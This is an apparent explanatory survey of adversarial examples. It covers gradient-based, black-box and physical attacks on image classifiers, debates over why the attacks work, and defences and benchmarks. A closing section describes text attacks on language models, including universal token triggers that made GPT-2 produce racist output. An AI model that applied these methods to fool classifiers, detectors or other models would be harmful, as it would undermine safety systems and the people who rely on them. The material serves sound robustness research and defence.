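In the best-known example, Goodfellow and colleagues altered a photograph that GoogLeNet, an image network, had labelled "panda". The change was too small to see, but the network labelled the altered photograph "gibbon" with 99 percent confidence. They also tested the method on handwritten digits, changing each pixel by up to 0.25 on a scale of 0 to 1. The error rate of a linear classifier trained to tell 3s from 7s rose from 1.6 percent to 99 percent. A neural network classifying all ten digits got 89.4 percent of the altered images wrong, with an average confidence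 of 97.6 percent in its wrong answers.

A single step has limits, because the slope at the starting point may be a poor guide further away. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, error rates under FGSM stayed between about 63 and 69 percent even as the budget grew sixteenfold, from 2 to 32 on a scale of 255.

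### Many small steps

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. It starts from a random point within the budget and repeats

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y))),

where α is the step size and Π is the projection, which moves any pixel that has gone beyond the budget back to the limit. Despite the name, the attacker is climbing the loss. In their digit experiments, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 0.3 and 40 steps of 0.01. A pixel that was 0.5 in the original can end up anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. If it started at 0.5 and every step pushed it upwards, it would reach 0.9, so the projection stops it at 0.8.

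FGSM alone cut an ordinary digit network's accuracy from 99.2 percent to 6.4 percent, so that network couldn't be used to measure how much stronger PGD was. Mądry and colleagues compared the attacks on networks they had trained to resist them. One such network, which classified small colour photographs, kept 56.1 percent accuracy under FGSM but only 45.8 percent under 20 steps of PGD. A digit network kept 95.6 percent under FGSM, 93.2 percent under 40 steps of PGD, and 89.3 percent when the attacker ran 100 steps from each of 20 random starting points. Testing only with FGSM would have overestimated how well both networks resisted attack.

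PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst possible change, because the loss has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found peaks of very similar height. They conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would do much better. They also noted that an isolated higher peak could still exist, so withstanding PGD is evidence of robustness but not proof.

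### The Carlini-Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner went back to looking for the smallest change that gives a chosen wrong answer. The condition "the model labels x + δ as t" is difficult for gradient methods to handle, because a label changes all at once. They replaced it with a quantity that changes smoothly and solved

minimise ‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ),

where, for an altered image x′,

f(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ ).

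Z(x′)ᵢ is the network's raw score for class i, before the final step that turns scores into probabilities. The inner part is how far the highest-scoring other class leads the target. If a network scores "stop sign" at 9 and "yield" at 4, and the attacker wants "yield", f is 5. When the two scores are equal, f is zero. The setting κ controls how confident the wrong answer should be. With κ = 3, the attacker keeps changing the input until "yield" leads by 3.

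Each pixel has to stay between 0 and 1, so the attacker writes it as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which always lies in that range, and searches over w instead. The constant c sets the balance between a small change and a successful one. The attacker chooses it by binary search, running a full search over w for each value. The attack uses raw scores rather than probabilities because the gradient of the target class's probability varies too much. It averaged about one millionth close to the original image and about one half near an adversarial example, so no single value of c works well in both places. Carlini and Wagner compared seven versions of f, and the ordinary training loss, which earlier attacks had mostly used, performed worst.

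The tests used targeted attacks on 1,000 images from each of three collections, with the target label chosen at random. The table gives the share of attempts that produced the target label, followed by the average L∞ change in the successful ones. An attack counted as successful no matter how large a change it needed. The iterative method in the middle row is close to PGD but has no random start.

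| Attack | Digits | Small colour photographs | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 42%, 0.26 | 51%, 0.029 | 2%, 0.064 |
| Iterative gradient sign | 100%, 0.19 | 100%, 0.014 | 99%, 0.01 |
| Carlini-Wagner (L∞ version) | 100%, 0.16 | 100%, 0.013 | 100%, 0.006 |

Most of the improvement comes from taking many steps instead of one, and the better objective then makes the changes smaller. On ImageNet, changing only the lowest bit of each pixel was enough to make the model give any chosen label. The L₂ and L∞ versions typically took 10 to 100 times as long as earlier attacks, but no attack took more than a few minutes per image, which is short enough to be practical for an attacker with one important image to disguise.

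### Attacks without the parameters

All these methods need the gradient, and computing it requires the model's parameters. A black-box attacker, who doesn't have the parameters, can instead build a substitute model or estimate the gradient from queries.

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, built a substitute without access to the target's training data. They sent the target a small set of images and trained the substitute on the labels it returned. To learn where the target's answers change, they then created new images by changing each existing one in the direction that most affected the substitute's output. They had the target label the new images, retrained the substitute and repeated the process. Sending the target random noise images didn't work, probably because they look nothing like real inputs.

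The first target was a digit classifier hosted by MetaMind, a company that trained models for customers. The researchers uploaded standard training images but never saw the resulting model. Starting with 150 digit images, they trained a substitute model that was only 81 percent accurate. They then used FGSM on the substitute, with a budget of 0.3, to alter 10,000 images, and the hosted model misclassified 84 percent of them. The researchers also trained a substitute starting with 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop's trackpad. It was 67 percent accurate after at most 6,400 labelled images, and the hosted model misclassified 79 percent of the images altered with it. A model hosted by Amazon misclassified 96 percent of the images altered for it, and one hosted by Google misclassified 89 percent.

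These figures need some qualification because the MetaMind model already got about 5 percent of unaltered digits wrong, and the tests counted any wrong answer, which is easier to get than a chosen one. The changes are also visible at a budget of 0.3, though people can still read the digits. With the same budget, the attack's success rate ranged from 43 to 76 percent across nine substitute designs, although Papernot and colleagues concluded that the design had little effect. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) found that the substitute needn't be the same kind of model as the target. Neural networks and logistic regression could both stand in for every other type tested except decision trees.

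An attacker who can make enough queries doesn't need a substitute. If the target returns a score with its answer, the attacker can measure slopes by changing the input slightly and seeing how the score moves. Doing this one pixel at a time is expensive: a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 inputs, so one gradient would take over half a million queries. The cheaper way is to pick a random direction u, query the target at x + σu and x − σu for some small σ, and compute

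[L(x + σu) − L(x − σu)] / 2σ.

This is the slope along u. Multiplying it by u and averaging over random directions gives a rough gradient, which is good enough for PGD. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) used this approach to make an ImageNet classifier give chosen wrong labels, with a budget of 0.05. It succeeded 99 percent of the time, with a median of about 11,550 queries. The same method worked against Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that Google had trained on its own data. This was a more realistic target than the one in Papernot and colleagues' Google test, a hosted model that customers were meant to train themselves.

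Many systems return only a label. Malware detectors, for example, often report only "malicious" or "benign". *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2018) treats this as a separate and harder setting for the attacker. One way to estimate a score is to send many noisy copies of an image and count how often the wanted label comes back. On ImageNet this raised the median number of queries to about 2.7 million. Another method, the boundary attack, published by Brendel, Rauber and Bethge in 2018, starts from an image that already gets the wrong answer and moves it step by step towards the original without letting the answer change. Lowd and Meek's search for disguised spam worked similarly. A service that counts queries can notice either method, while a transfer attack may need no queries once the attacker has a good substitute model.

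Attackers can also compute a single change in advance and add it to each new image. In *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2017), Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed a pattern that fooled a network on most photographs. Their method tests the pattern on each image in a set. Whenever the pattern fails, the method adds the smallest extra change that works and shrinks the total back to the size limit. With a limit of 10 on a scale of 255, the patterns changed the label of 78 to 94 percent of new images, depending on the network. A pattern computed for one of the networks also changed more than half of the labels given by each of the others tested.

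### Printed and physical attacks

Up to this point the attacker has edited the numbers that the model receives. Someone trying to mislead a camera can change only the object in front of it. The attack then has to survive printing, changes in lighting and distance, and the camera's own processing, any of which can wipe out a change of one or two grey levels. Researchers dealt with this by dropping the requirement that the change be invisible. They confined a large change to one plausible part of the scene, or optimised it to work on average over many conditions:

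maximise the average of log P(t | T(x + δ)) over random transformations T,

where each T is a simulated rotation, zoom, shift or change of brightness.

In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues printed patterns on eyeglass frames. Three of the researchers wore them in front of a camera in a windowless room, which kept the lighting steady. The team knew the parameters of the face-recognition networks, which failed to recognise the wearers in at least 97 percent of the photographs. Impersonating a particular person was less reliable. One man passed as the actress Milla Jovovich in 88 percent of his photographs, while another attempt worked in only 16 percent.

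In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign. A road-sign classifier misclassified it as a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit sign in every image from stationary tests at various distances and angles, and in 84.8 percent of the frames sampled from video taken in a moving car. The tests covered only the classifier, not a full driving system, which would also have to find the sign in the scene and could compare many frames or consult a map.

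*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) describes a 3D-printed turtle designed to fool a classifier from any angle. The pattern on its shell was computed to make an ImageNet network classify it as a rifle. Of 100 photographs from different viewpoints, the network labelled 82 "rifle", 16 as some other wrong class and only 2 "turtle". A baseball made in the same way was labelled "espresso" in 59 percent of photographs.

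The three experiments show that adversarial examples can work in the physical world. However, all of these rates come from white-box attacks on known classifiers, and the researchers chose the object, the setting and the camera. The rates don't measure how often a sticker would fool a system when the attacker doesn't know its model or other safeguards.

### What attackers do in practice

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) compares research on adversarial examples with the behaviour of actual criminals. One of its three case studies looked at a phishing detector in commercial use, which looks for web pages that imitate a company's site to steal passwords. Of 4,600 samples on which the detector was uncertain, about 100 were adversarial. Their makers had used simple methods that require no gradients, such as cropping, masking and blurring images.

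The study sampled only pages the detector was uncertain about. A good gradient attack aims for a confident wrong answer, as Biggio and colleagues recommended in 2013, so the sample would have missed any page that succeeded this way. The study therefore shows that simple tricks are common, but gives only weak evidence that sophisticated ones are absent.

The results of a larger study are consistent with this. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran detectors on 451,514 real phishing pages collected between July 2021 and July 2023. They examined 6,000 missed pages by hand, 1,000 for each of six detectors. The table shows some results for the four detectors that compare logos, as percentages of the pages each one missed.

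| What the page showed | PhishIntention | Phishpedia | PhishZoo | Involution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A logo that looked like the one on file | 44.5 | 26.4 | 64.9 | 24.0 |
| An outdated logo | 15.4 | 19.4 | 0.8 | 10.2 |
| No logo | 4.4 | 8.8 | 3.7 | 4.8 |
| A recoloured logo | 5.2 | 5.8 | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| A different background behind the logo | 2.6 | 15.7 | 2.6 | 0.7 |
| Text added to the image | 3.6 | 1.3 | 7.9 | 15.3 |
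| A pop-up or blurring | 6.3 | 3.6 | 0.2 | 3.7 |

For three of the four detectors, most misses involved a change that anyone could see. Some of these probably weren't attacks at all, since a criminal who copies an old page also copies its outdated logo. Updating the detectors' stock of logos, without adding any defence against adversarial examples, raised Phishpedia's detection rate from 74 to 88 percent on pages imitating brands it knew. The first row is harder to interpret, because those logos looked right to a person but the detector did not recognise them. A subtle adversarial change could cause this, but so could ordinary differences in image quality. Ji and colleagues also made their own adversarial logos, which could defeat the logo-based detectors and transfer between them.

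In network intrusion detection, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats an earlier finding of no concrete evidence that any real attacker has used gradients. An outsider usually can't query such a detector, and its features depend on one another in ways that limit what an attacker can change. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed a number of the published cases catalogued as "real-world" adversarial attacks and noted that some were by academics who attacked real products without malice. Those cases leave open who else would want to carry out such attacks.

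Part of the gap between research and practice comes from what researchers choose to attack. Most papers test a model in isolation, but in practice it is one part of a larger system, as Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues point out in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) adds that real attackers seldom have the model's parameters and don't need to keep their changes invisible. Being free to make visible changes helps the attacker. A phisher, for example, can simply delete a logo instead of keeping the change within a numerical limit such as 0.01.

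The usual reply is that worst-case tests measure a model's robustness, not how often attacks happen. Carlini and Wagner describe an attack as a way to put an upper limit on that robustness. If the attack finds an adversarial example at some distance from the original input, the model can't be secure at that distance, whether or not anyone exploits it. Counting past attacks can't reveal this, because criminals have no reason to use a difficult method while an easy one works, and may switch when defenders block the easy one.

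The reply holds only for the changes that the test allows. A network that withstands every L∞ change of 0.01 may still fail when someone crops the image, since cropping changes many pixels by far more than that. A worst-case test of a phishing detector over small pixel changes would therefore miss most of the visible tricks that Ji and colleagues recorded. Apruzzese and colleagues ask for precise threat models that account for what an attack costs, not for an end to such research. That would mean testing against cheap visible edits as well as small invisible ones.

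*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) showed that gradient attacks can work against a system in everyday use, in this case Gmail. Gmail uses a small model called Magika to identify the type of each attached file and send it to the right malware scanner. The researchers fooled Magika in 90 percent of cases by changing 13 bytes of a malicious file, so that the file went to an unsuitable scanner. Magika's parameters were public, which removed the main obstacle attackers usually face. The paper also considers an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best, without computing gradients. Google has since deployed a defence the researchers developed.

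## Why adversarial examples exist and which defences hold

Researchers still disagree about why a change too small to see can alter a network's answer. If adversarial examples come from flaws such as overfitting, better training should remove them with little loss of accuracy. If they arise because networks rely on real patterns in the data that people can't see, a robust network has to stop using those patterns and will lose some accuracy.

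### Near-linear behaviour and high dimensions

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples exist because deep networks are too linear, not because they are extremely nonlinear, as researchers first guessed. A linear classifier with many inputs is easy to fool because tiny changes to thousands of pixels add up, as in the earlier example with 10,000 pixels. Designers build deep networks from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train, so deep networks should share the weakness. The success of FGSM, which treats the loss as linear, supports this explanation. Goodfellow and colleagues also found that RBF networks, which are much less linear, were harder to fool.

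This argument shows that near-linear behaviour is enough to produce adversarial examples, but not that it causes them in deep networks. Many networks divide their input space into regions and are exactly linear within each one. If linearity were the whole explanation, an image and its FGSM version should lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they lie in different regions, and that the network is less linear in the FGSM direction than in a random one. This weakens the linear explanation but does not rule it out, because neighbouring regions can have similar slopes.

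Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) proposed a geometric explanation instead in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*. For a simple synthetic dataset, they proved that any model's error rate limits how far the average input can be from the nearest misclassified one. For example, if points are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, a classifier might err only on a cap around one pole that covers 0.1 percent of the surface. In so many dimensions, nearly all points lie close to the equator, and the cap begins only about 0.14 above it. A typical point is therefore about 0.14 from an error, while two random points are about 1.4 apart.

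Photographs don't lie on a sphere, and geometry can't fully explain why classifiers of photographs have adversarial examples. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues point out in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that researchers have trained fairly robust classifiers on standard image collections, which would be impossible if every classifier's errors had to lie so close to ordinary images.

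### Predictive patterns that people don't see

Ilyas and colleagues start from two premises. The first is that training rewards a classifier for using any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not people can perceive it. The second is that ordinary image collections contain patterns that predict the label well but that a tiny change to the image can reverse. It follows that networks will learn these patterns, and that an attacker can reverse them while the picture looks the same to a person. Different networks trained on similar data should learn similar patterns, which would explain why adversarial examples transfer between them.

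To make this precise, suppose there are two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is a function f that turns an image into a number. It is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero, and robustly useful if

average of [ min over allowed δ of y·f(x + δ) ] > 0.

Suppose that cat photographs always have an average brightness of 0.51 and dog photographs 0.49, and let the feature f be the average brightness minus 0.5, divided by 0.01. Then f is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, so it is a useful feature that predicts the label perfectly. But it is not robust, because an attacker who can change each pixel by 0.03 can darken a cat photograph until f falls to −2.

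The main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Ilyas and colleagues first trained an ordinary classifier. For each training image, they picked a target class, used PGD with an L₂ budget of 0.5 to alter the image and move the classifier's prediction towards that class, and labelled the altered image with that class. To a person, the new training set looks like ordinary photographs with wrong labels. They trained a new network on this set and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels. They also ran the experiment on nine groups of ImageNet classes.

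| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on ImageNet groups |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, target class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, target is always the next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10 percent on CIFAR-10. The last row matters most because that set's visible content is misleading. Every cat has the label "deer", so a network that learned from visible shapes would call new cats deer and get almost everything wrong. To reach 43.7 percent, the network had to learn from the small alterations, and what it learned also worked on unaltered photographs.

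In a reverse experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images to contain mainly the features that a robust network used. A network trained in the ordinary way on these images had 48 percent accuracy under attack with an L₂ budget of 0.25, compared with 4 percent for one trained on the original images.

### Objections and replies

The online journal *Distill* published several objections in August 2019. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that the alterations contained faint traces of visible features. He trained a linear model restricted to ten robust features. It reached 23.5 percent accuracy when trained on the images with random targets, so visible features explain part of that result. When trained on the images with shifted labels, it scored 6.8 percent, which is below chance, and Goh concluded that the result from this version of the experiment was better supported.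 The original team replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) that they had designed the shifted labels partly to rule out such traces.

*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) presents adversarial examples that exploit no shared pattern. The attack pushes one network towards the wrong answer while keeping ten similar networks on the right one. With an L∞ budget of 8/255, it fooled the first network 98.6 percent of the time, but 0.8 percent of the examples transferred to a newly trained network, compared with 52.1 percent for ordinary PGD. When Nakkiran repeated the experiment with shifted labels, a network trained on these examples classified 2.5 percent of real photographs correctly, compared with 23.7 percent for PGD.

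Nakkiran also showed that overfitting alone can make a network vulnerable to adversarial examples. He trained a network to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones, with a tenth of the labels wrong. A classifier for this task can withstand changes of 0.9 per pixel, but once his network had fitted the wrong labels, changes of 0.01 per pixel fooled it on almost every test image.

Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, and that fixing bugs won't remove those. They also thought Nakkiran's result supported their view, since the examples that didn't transfer were also the ones from which a new network learned nothing. The two sides therefore disagreed less than the titles of their papers suggest.

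Eric Wallace objected that the new network may just be copying the old one, since networks can learn from another model's mistakes even without adversarial changes. The team replied that the effect appears across different network designs, so the new network can't be copying parameters. If it copies features, those features must be useful on real photographs, as the team had argued.

Later work has narrowed the claim. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether non-robust features help networks that learn in other ways, such as by filling in hidden parts of an image. In the worst of four training methods, non-robust features gave 0.307 of the accuracy that the original images gave, and robust features gave 0.791. Li and colleagues call non-robust features shortcuts that suit one kind of training. These results don't contradict the experiment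 with shifted labels, because that experiment concerned only ordinary classifiers.

In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) measured how common each kind of adversarial example is. They trained four more copies of the attacked network and checked whether an altered image also changed the copies' outputs. If the image barely changed them, they counted it as a bug in that one network. On CIFAR-10, bugs made up about 40 percent of successful attacks at an L∞ budget of 3/255, but only 0.2 percent at 8/255. At the budgets researchers usually test, attacks on ordinary networks therefore rely almost entirely on shared features. They also repeated the reverse experiment. At 8/255, the network trained on "robust" images kept only 2 percent accuracy under attack, compared with 61.6 percent for one trained directly to resist attack, so changing the data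 alone gives little protection.

None of this explains why networks learn features that are so easy to disturb. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that networks store more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap and an attacker can change many of them slightly to change another a lot. In toy networks with 100 features and 20 hidden units, more overlap made the networks easier to attack, and training them to resist attack reduced the overlap. For a full-sized image network, Gorton and Lewis had only an indirect measure of overlap and no way to control it, so they could test only whether training the network to resist attack reduced the overlap.

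### Defences that failed

Many early defences left the network's features alone and tried to block the attack, some by detecting and rejecting adversarial inputs. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner examined ten detection methods and got past all of them. An attacker who knows about a detector can add its score to the attack's objective and look for a change that fools both the classifier and the detector. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) describes small changes that defeated several detectors together, and concludes that the combined detectors were not much stronger than the individual ones.

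Other defences hid the gradient without removing the adversarial examples. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed how to attack them. Suppose a defence rounds each pixel to one of 16 grey levels before classifying the image. A very small change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Larger changes can still alter the rounded value and affect the classification. The attacker can keep the rounding when running the network but leave it out when computing the gradient, which is then good enough to guide the attack.

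The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes two other ways a defence can obscure gradients. If it alters the input at random, the gradient differs each time, but the attacker can average it over many runs. If it passes the input through a network repeatedly, the gradient may become extremely small or large. A tester can check for these problems by removing the limit on how much the attack may change the input. An attack that can replace the whole image should always succeed, so if it still fails, the attack is faulty.

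Athalye and colleagues applied their methods to nine defences accepted at a leading machine learning conference in 2018 and circumvented seven. After that, more researchers tested their defences with adaptive attacks, but often not well enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen defences whose designers had already tried such attacks. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, and they concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each one must be designed for a particular defence.

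These failures led to the rule that a defence must be tested against adaptive attacks, which are designed to break that specific defence. Resisting older attacks does not show that it will resist new ones.

### Training on the worst case

One of the two defences that withstood the 2018 tests was adversarial training, in the form developed by Mądry and colleagues. It chooses the parameters θ to solve

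min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximum is the problem the attacker solves, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the altered images. In practice, for each batch of images, the trainer holds the parameters fixed and runs PGD to find damaging changes, then holds those changes fixed and moves the parameters one step against the gradient.

In the earlier linear classifier with 10,000 pixels, an attacker with a budget of 0.01 could shift the score by 1, so an image is safe only if its score is more than 1 past the boundary. A pixel that is on average 0.005 brighter than mid-grey in one class and 0.005 darker in the other helps an ordinary classifier a little, but an attacker who can change it by 0.01 can more than cancel its contribution. Adversarial training therefore pushes the pixel's weight towards zero. It also reduces the model's reliance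 on the useful but non-robust features described by Ilyas and colleagues, and losing these features usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

The attack used in training has to be strong. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on a mixture of ordinary and FGSM images, which cut its error rate under FGSM from 89.4 to 17.9 percent. Mądry and colleagues trained with PGD instead. They found that at larger budgets, networks trained with FGSM learned to recognise the narrow set of changes it produces and had no resistance to PGD.

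On CIFAR-10, with an L∞ budget of 8/255 (about 3 percent of the brightness range), training this way lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 95.2 to 87.3 percent, but the network kept the 45.8 percent accuracy under PGD mentioned earlier. Training used seven PGD steps per batch, so it took roughly eight times as much computation as ordinary training. The networks also had to be larger. Small networks that could classify unaltered digits well gave every image the same label when trained on PGD examples.

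### Guarantees from random noise

Adversarial training offers no proof that a stronger attack won't succeed. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a guarantee that covers every attack within a certain distance of the original image, including attacks not yet invented. To classify an image, the defender makes many copies, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of each copy, runs an ordinary classifier on each one and returns the most common answer.

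Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. The answer can't change if the L₂ size of the attacker's change is below

R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)].

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. If σ = 0.5 and the noisy copies get the label "dog" 90 percent of the time and "cat" 10 percent, then

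R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64.

The guarantee works because changing the image only shifts the cloud of noisy copies. A shift of 0.64 is 1.28 standard deviations of the noise. In the worst case, it lowers the probability of "dog" from 0.9 to 0.5 and raises that of "cat" from 0.1 to 0.5. After any smaller shift, "dog" is still more probable than "cat".

The certified distances are short. A change of 0.64 spread evenly over the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 pixel colour image moves each value by less than half of one of the 255 brightness steps. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49 percent accuracy against changes with an L₂ size below 0.5. Adding more noise increases σ but also makes the images harder to classify, which lowers p_A. The defender also has to estimate the probabilities by running the classifier many times, so each certificate has a small chance of being wrong. According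 to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022), ordinary Gaussian noise gives guarantees only in the L₂ norm. Other researchers have since tried differently shaped noise.

### Image robustness in 2026

The usual benchmark is RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests image classifiers with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 adversarially trained models from the leaderboard with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model, a large network by Amini and colleagues, is 93.6 percent accurate on unaltered images, compared with 99.5 percent for the best ordinary classifier. Its accuracy falls to 75.28 percent under attack with an L∞ budget of 8/255. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) instead ranks Bartoldson and colleagues' network, which has the same design, first. Accuracy under attack has risen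 by almost 30 percentage points since Mądry and colleagues' network, which was evaluated with a weaker test.

The averages are much lower. The table gives percentages, except in the last column, which shows how many percentage points less accurate the robust models were on unaltered images than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design.

| Images, norm and budget | Models | Unaltered images | Under attack | Best ordinary model, unaltered images | Average loss |
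|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5 | 53.4 | 99.5 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, L₂, 0.5 | 20 | 91.8 | 76.4 | 99.5 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), L∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6 | 32.1 | 96.1 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, L∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1 | 46.7 | 91.0 | 8.5 |

The last column is a fairer measure of the accuracy lost to robustness than the gap to the best ordinary model, because that model may have a better design. For about half the models, though, Bunzel had to use the accuracy of a related design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one.

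Tramèr and colleagues argue that an automatic attack can't replace an adaptive one. AutoAttack is automatic, so an attack built for a particular model might lower that model's score. Each score also applies to only one norm. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models under several norms and found a worst-case gap that averaged 23.5 percentage points.

Larger models and more data probably won't close the remaining gap. In a 2024 study of how robustness grows with scale, Bartoldson and colleagues predicted that CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack at 8/255 would level off at about 90 percent. They estimated that people would do no better, because some altered images no longer clearly show the original object.

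## Adversarial text and images against language models

An attacker can make a pixel 1 percent brighter but can't change a word by such a small amount. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the attacker can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to those numbers. But following the gradient usually leads to numbers that match no token, and the attacker can only enter tokens. The attacker also can't try every text, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ sequences of 20 tokens.

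Text also has no obvious measure of a small change. A picture still looks the same if no pixel value changes by more than 0.01, but changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

### Distracting sentences

One early approach was to add text that does not change the correct answer. Jia and Liang tested models that answer questions about a Wikipedia paragraph by picking out a phrase from it (*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, 2017). They added a sentence to the end of the paragraph that resembled the question but was about something else. If the question asked which division of ABC handles domestic television distribution, the new sentence might name a division of NBC that handles foreign distribution. They generated the sentences with a set of rules, and paid workers corrected the grammar and removed any that contradicted the right answer. The attack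 then used whichever of up to five versions produced the worst response.

The average F1 score of sixteen published models fell from 75.4 to 36.4. F1 measures, from 0 to 100, how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one. People's scores also fell, from 92.6 to 79.5, but their lower score was based on the worst of several responses, so it included ordinary mistakes. In a fairer comparison, which used a single sentence chosen at random, people scored 89.2 and the models averaged about 47.

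These models missed changes in meaning and treated a sentence as an answer because it shared words with the question. Jia and Liang point out that image classifiers have the opposite weakness, since they react to changes that don't affect what the image shows.

The attack was stronger when the added text didn't have to be grammatical. When the attacker could add any ten words, and could use up to thousands of queries per question to choose them, the average score for four of the models fell from 75.7 to 6.7. These jumbled words transferred less well to other models than the grammatical sentences did.

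Training on distracting sentences raised one model's score under attack from 34.8 to 70.4, but most of the gain disappeared when Jia and Liang changed the attack. They moved the added sentence to the start of the paragraph and used a different set of fake answers. The retrained model then scored 39.2, compared with 34.3 for the original model. It had mostly learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the first set of fake answers, much as image networks trained on FGSM learned to resist only FGSM.

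### Swapping letters and words

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, found a way to use gradients despite the gaps between tokens. They treated each position in the text as a row of switches, one for each letter, with exactly one switch on. The gradient gives a slope for every switch, including those that are off, and the effect of replacing letter a with letter b is roughly

change in loss ≈ (slope for b) − (slope for a).

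If the slopes are 1.5 and 0.2, the swap should raise the loss by about 1.3. This estimate can be wrong because slopes are reliable only for small changes and a swap is a large one, but one gradient computation is enough to rank every possible swap by its estimated effect.

The attack targeted a classifier that reads news stories letter by letter and sorts them into four topics. The attacker could change up to 10 percent of the letters, but no change could produce another word in the classifier's vocabulary, so the results looked like typing errors. On more than nine stories in ten, the attack caused a wrong answer with at least 90 percent confidence. To cause a wrong answer with 50 percent confidence, it changed 4.2 percent of the letters on average. People still sorted the altered stories with a median accuracy of 85.7 percent, compared with 87.5 percent on the originals.

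Training on altered stories reduced the attack's success rate from 98 to 69 percent. It also lowered the error rate on unaltered stories from 8.3 to 7.7 percent, whereas training on altered images usually raises the error rate on unaltered ones.

Fooling a model by swapping whole words was much harder. Ebrahimi and colleagues tested this on a classifier of film reviews, allowing only replacements with a similar meaning and the same part of speech. With one or two swaps, they could fool it on just 41 reviews, 2 percent of those it had classified correctly.

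### One text for every input

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, used a similar search to find short sequences of tokens that cause errors when added to any input. They called these sequences triggers, although the weakness came from ordinary training and not from a planted backdoor.

The researchers tried the method on several tasks:

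- **Film reviews.** Three words, none of them expressing an opinion, cut a classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2 to 29.1 percent.
- **Inference.** The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A single added word made one model label 99.4 percent of the sentences that did follow as contradictions.
- **Reading comprehension.** Text added to the paragraph made a model give an answer chosen by the attacker to between 32 and 48 percent of questions, depending on the type of question.
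- **Text generation.** Six tokens made GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, produce explicitly racist statements in 63 of 100 samples. The same tokens worked on a version three times as large in 58 percent of samples.

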